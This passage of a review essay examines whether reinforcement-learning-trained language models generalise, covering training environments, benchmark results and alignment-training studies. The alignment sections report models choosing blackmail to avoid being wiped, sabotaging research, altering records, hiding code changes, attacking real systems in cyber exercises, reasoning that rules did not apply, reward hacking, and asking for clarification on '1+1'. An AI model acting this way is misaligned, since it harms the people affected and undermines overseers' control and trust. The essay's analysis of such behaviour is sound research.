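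Over three runs, the mixed training raised the share of derivation on the length-changing functions from 48% to 93%, and accuracy from 5% to 22%. Accuracy on the original kind of problem stayed at about 91%. Training on the same total number of functions, all of the original kind, did not help, so the gains came from adding problems that rewarded a different method rather than from adding more problems.

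Even so, the improved model failed on more than three-quarters of the hardest problems, usually after choosing the right method. When three-quarters of the training problems had only one answer, the model used derivation even more but was less accurate, making more arithmetic mistakes and sometimes giving fewer answers than the problem asked for. Choosing a method and carrying it out need separate practice, as the experiments on composition also suggested.

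The training transferred to ordinary mathematics to some extent. The average score over six benchmarks was 35.1% for the starting model, 35.9% after the original training and 39.8% after the mixed training. Two of the six benchmarks have only 30 problems each, so one extra correct answer raises the score on either by more than 3 points.

The researchers chose a model that would show the effect, setting aside Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which reached only 27% on the basic problems after training, and Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which reached 98% after 20 steps. The experiment shows that RLVR can teach a model a good method that it later drops, but does not measure how often this happens. It also suggests including training problems that the bad method cannot solve.

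### The case for more environments

A developer who finds that mathematics training does not help with law could either look for the right few problems to add, as Pang and Wang did, or train on so many kinds of problem that the model has little chance to specialise. The second approach uses reinforcement learning environments, each of which consists of a setting where a model can act, such as a copy of a shopping website, and the rules for what each action does. Developers set tasks in the environment, such as finding the cheapest two-bedroom flat for certain dates, and supply a program or another model to score the result.

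Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*, predict that training across thousands of varied environments will produce models that adapt quickly to entirely new tasks. They wrote the essay for Mechanize, a company that sells training environments. They argue by analogy with GPT-3. Before it, developers got the best results by fine-tuning a language model for each task. GPT-3, pretrained on a much larger body of text, could often match those models after seeing a few examples. Barnett and colleagues think reinforcement learning is still at the earlier stage, in which models train on narrow tasks and learn skills that break down outside them.

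They estimate how much training this would take. DeepSeek-R1, an early reasoning model, trained on about 600,000 mathematics problems, which would take a person about six years of continuous work at five minutes each. Raising the computation for reinforcement learning a thousandfold, to about the level of pretraining, would require about 6,000 years of such work, which they round to 10,000. To supply enough tasks, they propose having models rebuild existing software from a detailed specification, since a program can check whether the copy behaves like the original.

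The analogy gives a reason to try this but doesn't show that it will work. Pretraining text covered an enormous range of subjects because people had already written it for their own purposes, while rebuilt software covers only what software does. Barnett and colleagues accept that exact copying is an unusual task and doubt that it would lead to good high-level management or planning outside software.

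Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents*, are more specific about what should vary, and distinguish new environments from new tasks. They define an environment by its possible states and actions, how actions change the state, what the model can observe and what feedback it gets. A task adds a goal, constraints, a starting point and a test of success. In a simulated shop, refunding a different order is a new task, while requiring a manager to approve each refund, or having the search tool show only ten results at a time, makes a new environment.

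They argue that more tasks in one environment mainly make a model better at that environment. To adapt when the rules change, it needs training in environments whose rules differ in ways it can detect. Two environments with different code count as the same if no sequence of actions would reveal the difference. This is the same idea as Pruthi and colleagues' rule that two sequences of operations are equivalent if they always give the same output.

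The paper by Zhang and colleagues contains no experiments. Its mathematical argument shows that maximising performance in one environment is a different goal from maximising average performance over many. Training on more tasks therefore doesn't guarantee good performance in other environments, though it could still help. Zhang and colleagues also accept that a company whose software rarely changes may need only more tasks.

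### New tasks and new environments compared

*Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (Xi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measured both kinds of transfer with the same models in five text-based environments: an online shop, a search engine, a crafting game, a household, and a grid of rooms and objects. Transfer within an environment was strong. Training a 7-billion-parameter model only on the easier shopping tasks raised its score on the harder ones from 17% to 78%.

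They then trained a model in each environment and tested it in the other four. The table shows the gain in percentage points for two sizes of Qwen2.5.

| Trained in | 3B: same environment | 3B: other four | 7B: same environment | 7B: other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop | 72.6 | 6.3 | 57.9 | 4.8 |
| Search engine | 18.1 | 4.7 | 14.9 | 5.9 |
| Crafting game | 59.4 | −0.7 | 47.3 | 6.7 |
| Household | 78.6 | 4.9 | 65.4 | 3.1 |
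| Grid | 24.7 | 1.4 | 21.8 | −3.2 |

The gains average 51 and 41 points in the training environment and about 3 points elsewhere, where some scores fell. The larger model's score in the shop, for example, dropped from 29% to 10% after training in the grid. The grid is the only one of the five environments that gives the model a list of valid actions at every step, so the model may have come to depend on that list.

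These results support Zhang and colleagues' distinction between tasks and environments. They don't show that training in more environments would help, because each model in the table trained in only one.

*EnterpriseBench Corecraft* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) tests a much larger model in a more realistic setting. The paper comes from Surge AI, which sells training environments. The simulation covers the customer support department of a computer parts shop, with 23 tools and over 2,500 records of customers, orders, policies and so on. In a typical task, the model might check whether the parts in an order fit together, suggest a replacement and work out the new price. Experts wrote criteria for each task, and another model judged which ones the answer met. The reward in training was the share of criteria met, but the model passed a test task only if its answer met them all.

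The team trained GLM 4.6, a model with 357 billion parameters, on 1,000 tasks and tested it on 150 others from the same shop. Its pass rate rose from 25.4% to 36.8%. Because the team split the tasks at random, the gain is evidence of transfer to new tasks in a familiar environment. The next table gives results on other developers' benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Calling one tool correctly (BFCL Simple) | 91.5 | 93.5 |
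| Calling several tools at once (BFCL Parallel) | 91.0 | 95.5 |
| Customer service in another shop (τ²-Bench Retail) | 68.7 | 76.1 |
| Long tasks in 32 applications (Toolathlon) | 18.8 | 25.6 |

Toolathlon is the most informative of these because it involves work such as managing servers and marking coursework, with 604 tools. After training, the model passed 19 of the 108 tasks in all three runs, up from 10. It also took more steps per task, an average of 33 compared with 28 before. This is better transfer than Xi and colleagues found, and it came from training in one environment.

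Mehta and colleagues attribute the gain to the realism, variety and quality of their environment, but they did not compare it with any other and list that comparison as future work. Training in a cruder simulation might have helped as much, by teaching the model to call tools correctly and check its work. GLM 4.6 may also have used similar tools in its earlier training, so the gain could reflect better use of skills it already had.

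### Does adding environments help?

*RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) varied the number of training environments. The team wrote 400 environments, which are programs that generate problems and check the answers, including sorting, Sudoku and integration. Each program makes its problems harder once the model gets 90% right. The team held out 50 programs and trained on up to 256 of the rest. Scores on the held-out programs kept improving as the number of training programs grew.

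In a second experiment, they took a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already trained until it stopped improving, and trained it on all 400 new kinds of problem. Its average score on six outside benchmarks in mathematics, programming and logic rose by 3.4 points. Continuing its original training on the old problems instead raised the average by 0.5 points, with more than three times the computation.

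Zeng and colleagues call these programs environments, but by Zhang and colleagues' definition most are closer to tasks. Whether the problem is Sudoku or sorting, the model reads a question and writes an answer, and only the goal and the method of checking the answer change. The experiment is therefore good evidence that adding new kinds of task helps, even when the rules of interaction stay the same.

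Evidence on environments with tools is weaker. *EnvFactory* (2026) reports that three small models did steadily better on unseen tool-use tasks as the number of training environments rose from 50 to 75 to 85. The gain from 50 to 75 was larger than the gain from 75 to 85, which the paper interprets as diminishing returns. But the first step added 25 environments and the second only 10, so the second gain should be smaller even if every environment helped equally.

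*A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) compared training on 25,000 real programming-contest problems with training on 20,000 artificial ones from four environments (induction, abduction, deduction and fuzzing). The artificial problems led to better results on mathematics, which was outside the training domain. The two sets differed in source as well as variety, so the comparison cannot show that having four environments caused the improvement.

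Mixing training domains can also lower scores. Hu and colleagues trained a model on equal shares of their mathematics, programming and knowledge problems, keeping the total at about 40,000. The model gained 1.9 points in programming but lost 3.6 in mathematics and 2.2 in knowledge. Most of the mathematics loss came from one benchmark, the same 500 problems on which their other runs disagreed, so this is weak evidence against mixing.

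The largest of these collections has 400 environments, and most of the models are small. Barnett and colleagues' prediction concerns thousands of environments and far more computation, so these experiments neither confirm nor refute it. Companies may already have tried training closer to that scale. Barber and Denain cite a 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year.

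### Another list, or a way around it?

The argument that no dataset can list every type of reasoning also applies to training environments, because even a thousand of them are a finite list. Adding more can help with environments outside the list only if the two groups share something. The steady improvement on Zeng and colleagues' held-out programs suggests that they do, at least when the same team wrote both groups.

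Training and test tasks may share a set of steps, as in the experiments on composition, or a way of finding out how an unfamiliar environment works. The second would be more valuable, because a model that tests what each tool does before relying on it could cope with rules that no developer thought to include. None of the experiments above checked whether models learn this by holding out one kind of rule completely. A team could, for example, train a model only in environments where every action can be undone, then test it where some actions are permanent.

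The list also systematically leaves out reasoning whose answers are hard to score, because RLVR needs a way to score answers and developers build environments where that is easiest. A program can check a sorted list or a refund, but it is much harder to check whether an old ruling on bicycles should govern electric scooters, because competent lawyers may disagree. Expert criteria like those in *Corecraft* extend the range somewhat, but only to work where experts can say in advance what a good answer must contain. If developers leave the same kinds of reasoning out of every environment, adding more such environments will not fill the gap, just as more translation tasks could not teach an operation missing from all of them.

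## Training on the reasons for good conduct

Developers who want a model to behave well face the same problem, because they can't write an example for every situation in which it might lie, cheat or harm someone. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) points out that good behaviour in training can also fit more than one motive, as in the two-rules proof. If every example shows a model refusing to sabotage a rival AI, the model could learn never to tamper with rivals or, more broadly, never to wrong anyone for the sake of its goals. Both rules fit the examples, but only the broader one forbids blackmail.

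Giving a reason for each refusal might determine which rule the model learns, as with the dog puzzles. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried this on Anthropic's Claude models in *Teaching Claude Why*.

### Why Claude resorted to blackmail

The main tests put a model in a fictional dilemma where misconduct would serve its goal. In one, the model reads a company's email and has instructions to serve American interests. It learns that a man who is about to wipe it is having an affair. It can either threaten to expose him or let the wipe go ahead. In other dilemmas, the model can sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the same work, Claude Opus 4 chose blackmail up to 96% of the time.

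Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations. Anthropic's training in good conduct might have accidentally rewarded bad behaviour, training in other skills might have encouraged it, or the training in good conduct might have had gaps. They mainly blame the gaps. When Anthropic trained the Claude 4 models, the vast majority of its examples of good conduct were ordinary chats, whereas in the blackmail test the model acts on its own and sends emails. The team suggests that a model without relevant training falls back on what it learned in pretraining, so it treats the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and acts as AIs often do in science fiction.

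Some of their evidence fits this account. Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged research more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, as if the training applied mainly to a character called Claude. Reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness reduced misconduct, so it probably did not cause the misconduct that remained. But these runs focused on good conduct, so they are weaker evidence about the effects of training in coding and other skills.

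### Refusals with and without reasons

The team first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on near-copies of the test. They had Claude write tens of thousands of similar dilemmas and respond to them, then used a judge model to select about 10,000 responses in which the assistant behaved well. Training on these only reduced the average misconduct rate across the three kinds of dilemma from 22% to 15%.

They then generated new responses with an extra instruction. In the most effective version, they told the model to think carefully about the role of AI agents, avoid deception, and object openly to unjust rules while leaving decisions to humans. The team removed the instruction before training and again kept only the responses that showed good conduct. This time misconduct fell to about 3%.

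Two published samples illustrate the difference. In one, written without the instruction, an assistant that assesses damaged ships refuses to sabotage a competing AI because that "would compromise my integrity". In the other, written with the instruction, an assistant explains that changing performance data would falsify records, and plans to tell people openly that the comparison with its rival is unfair. Both refuse, but the second assistant discusses its obligations at much greater length.

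The team wanted training data less like the test, so they wrote the "difficult advice" dataset, a set of conversations in which the user faces the dilemma and Claude gives advice. In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks whether automated defences should be allowed to affect more of the network without human approval. Claude declines to choose a threshold. It suggests automating only small, reversible measures and asks whether the approval process could be faster.

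| Training data | Tokens (millions) | Misconduct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22 |
| Near-copies of the test, good conduct only | 30 | 15 |
| Near-copies, with more reasoning about values | about 30 | 3 |
| Near-copies, with more reasoning about values | about 85 | 1 |
| Difficult advice | 3 | about 1 |

Training on the advice data worked as well as training on the largest set of near-copies, with about one twenty-eighth as many tokens. The model also had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour on an automated assessment covering many other situations. This is good evidence of transfer from giving advice to taking action. But the test may not have required new reasoning, since both tasks involve weighing a useful goal against a rule or someone's right to decide.

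### How the team made the advice data

The dataset took six steps to produce:

1. Divide Claude's constitution, the document in which Anthropic sets out how Claude should think and behave, into sections.
2. Generate scenarios in which a user needs help with a difficult problem.
3. Have Claude draft the user's message.
4. Have Claude review and improve that message.
5. Generate a response under an instruction to follow the constitution.
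6. Show Claude the whole conversation with the relevant section of the constitution, and have it rewrite the response to fit that section better.

The team left out some steps to see which ones mattered. Without step 4, the misconduct rate was 2%, within the margin of error of the full method. Without step 6, it was 19%, barely better than the original model.

That last result makes it less clear that the reasons made the difference. The responses from step 5 followed an instruction to respect the constitution, so they probably gave reasons too, yet training on them hardly helped. The rewriting could have improved the reasons, the advice or both, and the team did not separate these effects.

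The experiment with near-copies has a similar problem. Anthropic says in its shorter account that the better responses were rewritten to include deliberation, but Kutasov and colleagues report that the team generated new ones under a different instruction. The actions, tone and length could have changed along with the reasons. The number of examples probably does not explain the gap, because the team got similar results after cutting each dataset to 8,000 conversations.

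"Reasoning" in these experiments means the explanation Claude shows the user. The team turned off extended thinking, the private working a model can write before its response, so this is closer to training on short explanations than on long traces. The training may still work partly by changing what the model writes before it acts. After training on the advice data, Claude's response to the blackmail test listed five options and argued against threatening Kyle before choosing to comply. But models that chose blackmail often wrote out reasons too, so writing reasons before acting is not enough to prevent misconduct.

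### Documents and stories about good conduct

Kutasov and colleagues also taught the constitution through synthetic documents, which are texts that a model writes to resemble pretraining data. These included blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts about how Claude behaves, as well as stories about AIs that acted well. The stories narrated the characters' thoughts and feelings, and none were specifically about blackmail.

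Training on a large set of documents and stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. These models had received only light conversational fine-tuning, so the figures are not comparable with those in the table. Adding about 12,000 stories to the other documents reduced misconduct by a factor of 1.3 to 3. The team is unsure why the stories helped, and says any stories about kind and ethical AIs might have worked as well.

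The team tested whether such gains last by giving four versions of a smaller Claude model the same reinforcement learning. One version had received only general fine-tuning, and the other three had also trained on documents about the constitution. Anthropic reports that the versions that behaved better at the start still did so throughout. However, the reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness, so this does not show whether the gains would survive training that rewards something else.

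More varied training environments also helped. In another experiment, the team took chats in which users made harmful requests and added tool descriptions and more varied instructions. The tools were never useful, but adding these chats to the training mix made the model improve somewhat faster on the dilemmas. This fits the idea that the earlier chat-only training had left a gap.

### Do the reasons themselves help?

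A small experiment outside Anthropic separates the effect of reasons from that of other text more cleanly. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, de la Fuente and Conmy (2026) trained Qwen3-4B to put its final answers to mathematics questions in a box, then tested it on other kinds of question. The model boxed 10.3% of its answers to these other questions. When each training response began with a sentence saying that the model always boxes its final answer, it boxed 94.5%.

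That sentence states a rule without giving a reason for it, though it does specify that the rule covers all answers, which is unclear from the mathematics examples. But a neutral sentence, "This is one question from a larger set of problems", raised the figure to 62.5%. Other irrelevant sentences gave between 21.5% and 62.5%, and the researchers cannot explain why. Some of the benefit did not depend on the meaning of the added words, as with the jumbled explanations in Shah and colleagues' experiments.

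They also compared two kinds of advice on questions involving animals. Both made the same recommendations, but one gave reasons based on animal suffering and the other gave ordinary practical reasons. Models trained on the first kind showed more concern for animals in new situations. But the judge scored how much concern a response expressed, so the models may just have reproduced the kind of reasons they had seen.

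Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, tested the effect of reasons more directly and found that they made little difference to results on tests of honesty and misconduct. They trained three versions of gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights, each on a different constitution with the same five rules. One constitution gave no reasons, another said that the model must follow the rules because its constitution assigns them, and the third derived four of the rules from the other one, which was to favour America.

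This is only modest evidence against teaching reasons. Each constitution had a single training run, and the reasons were odd. In the third constitution, the reason to avoid harm is that America's lead in AI depends on the world's trust. A model might learn more from the ordinary reason, that harm is bad for the people who suffer it. Earlier in 2026, Chloe Li, Kutasov and others found that explaining the values behind rules made models less likely to reinterpret the rules to excuse breaking them.

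### Results from other developers

The closest replication of the advice experiment is Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits*. The team trained Gemini 3 Flash on similar conversations, which a larger Gemini model wrote and then refined. They tested it in four situations unlike the training data: as a therapist whose client has delusions, under pressure to break constraints, in dilemmas like Anthropic's, and in conversations with an auditor that kept changing its approach to provoke bad behaviour. The model showed mild to significant improvements in all four. Training on documents helped on most of the tests but was harder to get right.

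This shows that the method can work on another developer's model. It does not isolate the effect of reasons, because the team never compared the same advice with and without reasons. Like Kutasov and colleagues, they came to see critique and rewriting as the most important stage. They also found that, after training on many sensible requests for clarification, an early version of the model asked for clarification even when the question was "What is 1+1?".

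The results for documents are more mixed. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes an experiment on a model similar to o4-mini, a small reasoning model. One copy trained on 230,000 documents about AIs that chose good actions, and another trained on the same number about AIs that chose bad ones. The documents also explained why each AI avoided the alternative. Both copies then went through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in mathematics, coding and similar subjects, with no safety training.

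On questions close to the documents, the copy trained on good examples did better. Elsewhere, the two copies usually performed similarly, and on tests where the model acted as an agent, they did no better on average than a copy trained on neither set of documents. The exception was the blackmail test, where the copy trained on good examples behaved better. These documents described fictional choices, whereas Anthropic's also taught the contents of a constitution, so neither experiment directly replicates the other.

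Methods other than explaining reasons can also produce transfer. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios that targeted beneficial traits and found improvements beyond the training domains.

### Rules that the examples leave out

Baines and colleagues tested the gap in coverage directly, using invented rules. A model had to assign crews to trading voyages, either by choosing the cheapest or by following a charter based on fairness. In some experiments, both motives led to the same choice in every fine-tuning example. Before fine-tuning, the researchers trained some models on documents about the charter and others on documents about maximising profit.

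When the two motives later conflicted, the charter-trained version of GLM-4.5-Air followed the charter 90% of the time, and the profit-trained version chose profit 92% of the time. The documents determined which of two rules the models learned from the same examples. However, when the team changed 2% of the examples to favour profit over the charter, the charter-trained model followed the charter only 13% of the time. Favouring profit was a reasonable lesson to draw, since only the changed examples distinguished the motives. But a few badly chosen examples could therefore undo a great deal of work on a model's values.

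In another experiment, the documents covered all seven clauses of the charter, while the fine-tuning examples demonstrated only five. Training on the documents raised GLM-4.5-Air's adherence to the two clauses missing from the fine-tuning examples from 19% to 53%, and Gemma 3 27B's from 26% to 37%. The gains shrank when the team edited the documents to describe those two clauses instead of giving worked examples of them. Describing a rule therefore helped the models follow it without demonstrations, but not reliably.

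### When later training rewards misconduct

Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating. Khursheed and colleagues tested a similar case by rewarding their models for answering harmful requests written as mathematics problems. After 60 training steps, the original gpt-oss-20b gave harmful answers to 82% of new requests in this form, compared with 60% for the models trained on a constitution. By step 120, the rates were about the same.

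The constitution did affect how the models reasoned. In the constitution-trained models, 92% of harmful answers came after private reasoning that their rules did not apply, for example because a home-made blade was "just a small weapon". In the original model, 34% of harmful answers came after such reasoning. The share was about the same for models that had learned reasons for the rules as for models that had learned only the rules.

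A model can also endorse an idea without generalising from it as the developer hoped. Models that learn to cheat on programming tasks sometimes start to misbehave in other ways. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) tried to prevent this by training Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on documents that presented such cheating as a helpful way to find flaws in tests. The model came to approve of cheating, even when challenged. But once reinforcement learning had taught it to cheat, it misbehaved more widely than models that had never seen the documents. Telling the model during reinforcement learning that cheating was acceptable prevented the wider misconduct.

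Even harmless training can weaken good conduct, as training on the long mathematics traces did. De la Fuente and Conmy took two Qwen3-32B models that had learned to avoid misconduct in dilemmas like Anthropic's and continued training them on ordinary instructions. At its worst point, the model trained only on example conversations had lost 88% of its improvement, while the one also trained on documents had lost 39%. Each figure comes from a single run, but the difference suggests that training on documents can make good conduct last longer.

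### Misconduct outside the tests

According to Anthropic, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on the blackmail test. But the tests, like the training data, cover only a limited set of situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on near-copies of the test dilemmas, almost never chose blackmail, yet it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had the newer training.

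In a later study of simulated workplaces, Anthropic found AI agents altering records, hiding a code change and mislabelling a transcript. In 2026, Claude models attacked real systems during cybersecurity exercises, and one justified continuing by arguing that its targets were simulated. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack.

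## How the strongest models do on tasks built to be new

Most of the transfer experiments used small models, because training the strongest models many times with different data is too expensive. Outsiders cannot inspect the strongest models' training data either, but they can test whether these models fail on new problems, as claim (c) predicts. In 2025 the strongest models failed on most of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, whose designers wanted every task to be new. By November 2026 the best models solved almost all of them, and did nearly as well on the games in a newer test, ARC-AGI-3.

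### A new rule for every puzzle

The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit co-founded by François Chollet and Mike Knoop, produces the ARC-AGI tests. Each ARC-AGI-2 task shows a few pairs of coloured grids in which the same unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to another grid.

*ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the coloured rectangles in a grid are a key to the colours of the other shapes. If the rectangle with two holes is red, every other shape with two holes has to become red. The key is part of the puzzle, so a model can't learn it in advance.

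The team looked for pairs of tasks that one program could probably solve, so that no two tasks in the final set would overlap. The tasks require only basic ideas such as counting and symmetry, and at least two members of the public solved each one. The foundation scores models on 120 unpublished tasks.

Each task has its own rule, but the steps may be familiar. Chollet and colleagues designed the tasks to test whether a solver can combine familiar ideas in new ways. In the example, the solver counts holes, matches the numbers and changes colours. The tasks also require much the same type of reasoning, induction from a few examples.

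### Games without instructions

An ARC-AGI-3 task is a short game on a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells. The model can press a few keys or click on a cell. The prompt tells the model to win, but not what counts as winning or what the keys do, so the model has to find out by experimenting.

One of the games, tu93, is a maze with guards and moving patrols. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how the model played it when it could write and run code. The model first wrote a program to find routes through the maze, then one for the rules of combat and one for the patrols' movements. It used a fourth to compare its predictions with what happened.

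According to the ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the designers avoided words, numbers and anything resembling an existing video game. They also compared the games with each other. If one program could solve two games and was less than half as long as two separate programs, the games were probably too similar. The private games, which the foundation uses for scoring, share few mechanics with the 25 public ones.

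The score depends on how many actions the model takes. If a typical successful human player finishes a level in h actions and the model takes a actions, the model's score for that level is

S = (h / a)²

up to a limit slightly above the human level. Later levels count for more. Suppose a model plays a game with five levels. It matches the human player on the first three, takes twice as many actions on the fourth and never finishes the fifth. Its score is (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × ¼) / 15, or 47%.

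### Scores from May 2025 to November 2026

In May 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 3% on ARC-AGI-2, which Chollet and colleagues regard as no better than noise. By December, Claude Opus 4.5 had reached 37.6%, according to ARC Prize. The table gives the best scores in per cent for these and later models.

| Date | Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | ARC-AGI-3, adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
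| May 2025 | o3 | 3.0 | – | – |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6 | – | – |
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | – | 0.5 | – |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | 92.5 | 7.8 | – |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 | 95.0 | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8 | 70.3 | 100 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.8 | 79 | 97.7 |

Most of the later scores come from ARC Prize's *Results*. The two standard-setup scores for November come from Zvi Mowshowitz's posts *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (both 2026). ARC Prize does not label the setup for Claude Fable 5.2's 97.7%, but it was presumably adapted. Each ARC-AGI-2 score comes from a single run, so differences of a point or two between models mean little.

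The two setups for ARC-AGI-3 differ in what the model retains between actions. A game can take hundreds of actions, and on the standard setup the model loses its private reasoning after each one, so it has to write down anything it will need later. The adapted setup preserves that reasoning and summarises the conversation when it gets too long.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that these changes raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. The official setup had also deleted the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. Comparing GPT-5.6's 7.8% with GPT-6's 99.9% therefore exaggerates the progress, as The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out. Comparing 7.8% with 62.7% is fairer and still shows a large gain in two months.

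Neither setup gives the model any hints about the rules, so the games are equally new to it in both. Setups that researchers build around particular games are different. With one of these, Claude Opus 4.6's score on a version of one game rose from 0% to 97.1%, but its score on another game stayed at 0%.

Before launching the test, ARC Prize expected AI to need many more actions than people even when it solved a game. On the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. But ARC Prize does not consider this proof of general intelligence. Every game has fixed rules and a definite goal, unlike much of the real world.

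### Unpublished physics and unsolved mathematics

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 50 research problems in theoretical physics whose answers nobody has published. A world expert could solve a typical one in about a day or less.

One problem asks for the Page time of a black string in four dimensions. A black string is a stretched form of black hole, and the Page time is the point at which the entropy of the radiation stops growing. An earlier paper solved a similar problem in five dimensions. The solver has to adapt that paper's equations and then write a program to solve them numerically, which took one of the paper's authors about a day.

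GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 problems with web access, at an average cost of under $3 each, and 46 without it. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46 with or without it. Chandra and colleagues first marked several of GPT-6 Astra's answers wrong, then found that the errors were in the human solutions. Weaker models sometimes failed as claim (c) would suggest. On the black string problem, two of them used the five-dimensional formulas without adapting them.

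In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 papers by an unreleased model, with solutions to, or progress on, 372 open problems in mathematics. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that the model fully solved 63% of the problems and special cases of another 27%. About 42% came with complete computer-checkable proofs. OpenAI withdrew three of the papers.

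Of the roughly 4,000 problems OpenAI gave the model, it made progress on 9% and fully solved about 6%. Mathematicians had not solved these problems either, so the model's failures on the rest are poor evidence for claim (c). Its successes are good evidence against (c) as a general statement about new tasks, because the model could not have copied solutions that did not exist.

### Why a new answer may not need new reasoning

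Like freshly generated puzzles, most of the physics problems have new answers but need only familiar reasoning. Contributors often changed some conditions of a calculation from one of their recent papers. Chandra and colleagues call these "turn-the-crank" problems because known techniques are enough to solve them. Most models did about as well without web access as with it, which suggests that they had memorised much of the relevant literature. Some answers could also have leaked into training data, since some contributors used AI tools to solve their own problems. *PHYRD* (2026), another physics benchmark, is designed to separate reproducing a result from extending it. It has 63 "Reproduce" problems, which require derivations of published results, and 43 "Discover" problems, which change the theoretical conditions.

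With web access, GPT-6 Astra failed only one problem, which no other model solved either. The task was to find a differential equation that would produce a given curve. This calls for something like abduction, as the question about wet grass does. But the problem is loosely worded, and the expected solution doesn't strictly follow its terms, so this failure is weak evidence about abduction in general.

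The mathematical results vary more. One paper proves that the Riemann zeta function, which is closely connected to the spacing of the primes, has no zeros with a real part above 7/8. No earlier proof had excluded zeros from any strip of fixed width in the region where they might lie. Yet the paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible, which sounds like composition.

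Another paper may be closer to the new strategies that *OMEGA* tests for. It settles whether an algorithm can decide if any given polynomial equation has a solution in fractions. Mathematicians had been stuck because they could not find a certain kind of formula to define the whole numbers among the fractions, and the new proof does not use one.

Even a proof with a new strategy consists of deductive steps. Finding it may take analogy, guesswork and a long search, but the mathematical literature has many examples of these, and RLVR in mathematics gives a model practice at searching. The results show that models can use known types of reasoning to solve problems that experts had failed to solve, but not that they can use a type of reasoning their training lacked.

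### Mistakes on simple questions

The same generation of models still makes mistakes on questions that most people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 simple prompts, arranged in groups of four similar questions. In one prompt, the model is given a picture of coffee mugs and must count those at the front with no steam rising from them.

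The top five models answered between 96% and 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but on average they got all four questions in a family right only 85.8% of the time. Most of that drop would occur even if errors were independent, since a model that answered each question correctly 97% of the time would then get all four right about 89% of the time (0.97⁴).

This pattern suggests that the models are unreliable. Each of the top five could get at least one question right in every family, while a model that lacked the reasoning for a family would be more likely to fail all four questions. The tasks, such as counting and simple arithmetic, are also familiar. About 73% of all wrong answers involved visual perception, where extra reasoning helped much less than on text and symbols.

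The scores probably understate how well models do on ordinary simple questions, because the researchers built each family from a prompt that at least one model had got wrong in an earlier trial. Occasional mistakes still matter for new tasks, because errors add up over many steps unless the model catches them.

### Why the scores rose so quickly

Longer reasoning at test time explains part of the rise in scores on the ARC-AGI tests. The ARC-AGI-3 paper reports that, as of March 2026, language models without this longer reasoning still did poorly even on the original ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. ARC Prize's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731* reports that the model scored 46% on ARC-AGI-2 at low reasoning effort, 56% at high and 61.4% at maximum. Its weights were the same each time, so the extra reasoning probably caused the 15-point gain. But even at low effort, DeepSeek V4 Flash scored far above o3's 3% at medium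 effort, so most of the difference between the two models probably comes from training.

The pattern on ARC-AGI-3 is similar. On the standard setup, GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5% at low reasoning effort and 62.7% at maximum. On the adapted setup, it did not need a high effort setting to score well, reaching 96.7% with effort set to "none". The model could still learn from earlier moves and write text between them, so it may have done some of its reasoning that way.

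Training on similar puzzles is another likely cause. The designers of ARC-AGI-3 believe that developers trained models on large numbers of puzzles like those in ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, whether or not they meant to target the tests. A developer could have a model write new puzzles and solve them, check the solutions automatically, and train on the reasoning that led to correct answers. Repeating this could produce millions of examples. Even a secret test puzzle might then resemble something in the training data, a problem called distributional contamination.

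The designers' evidence comes from one of Gemini 3 Deep Think's solutions. The tests represent colours as numbers, and the prompt did not say which number meant which colour, but the model treated 3 as green and 6 as magenta, as the ARC-AGI puzzles do. This is good evidence that its training data included ARC-AGI material, but it is not good evidence that practising on that material caused the high scores.

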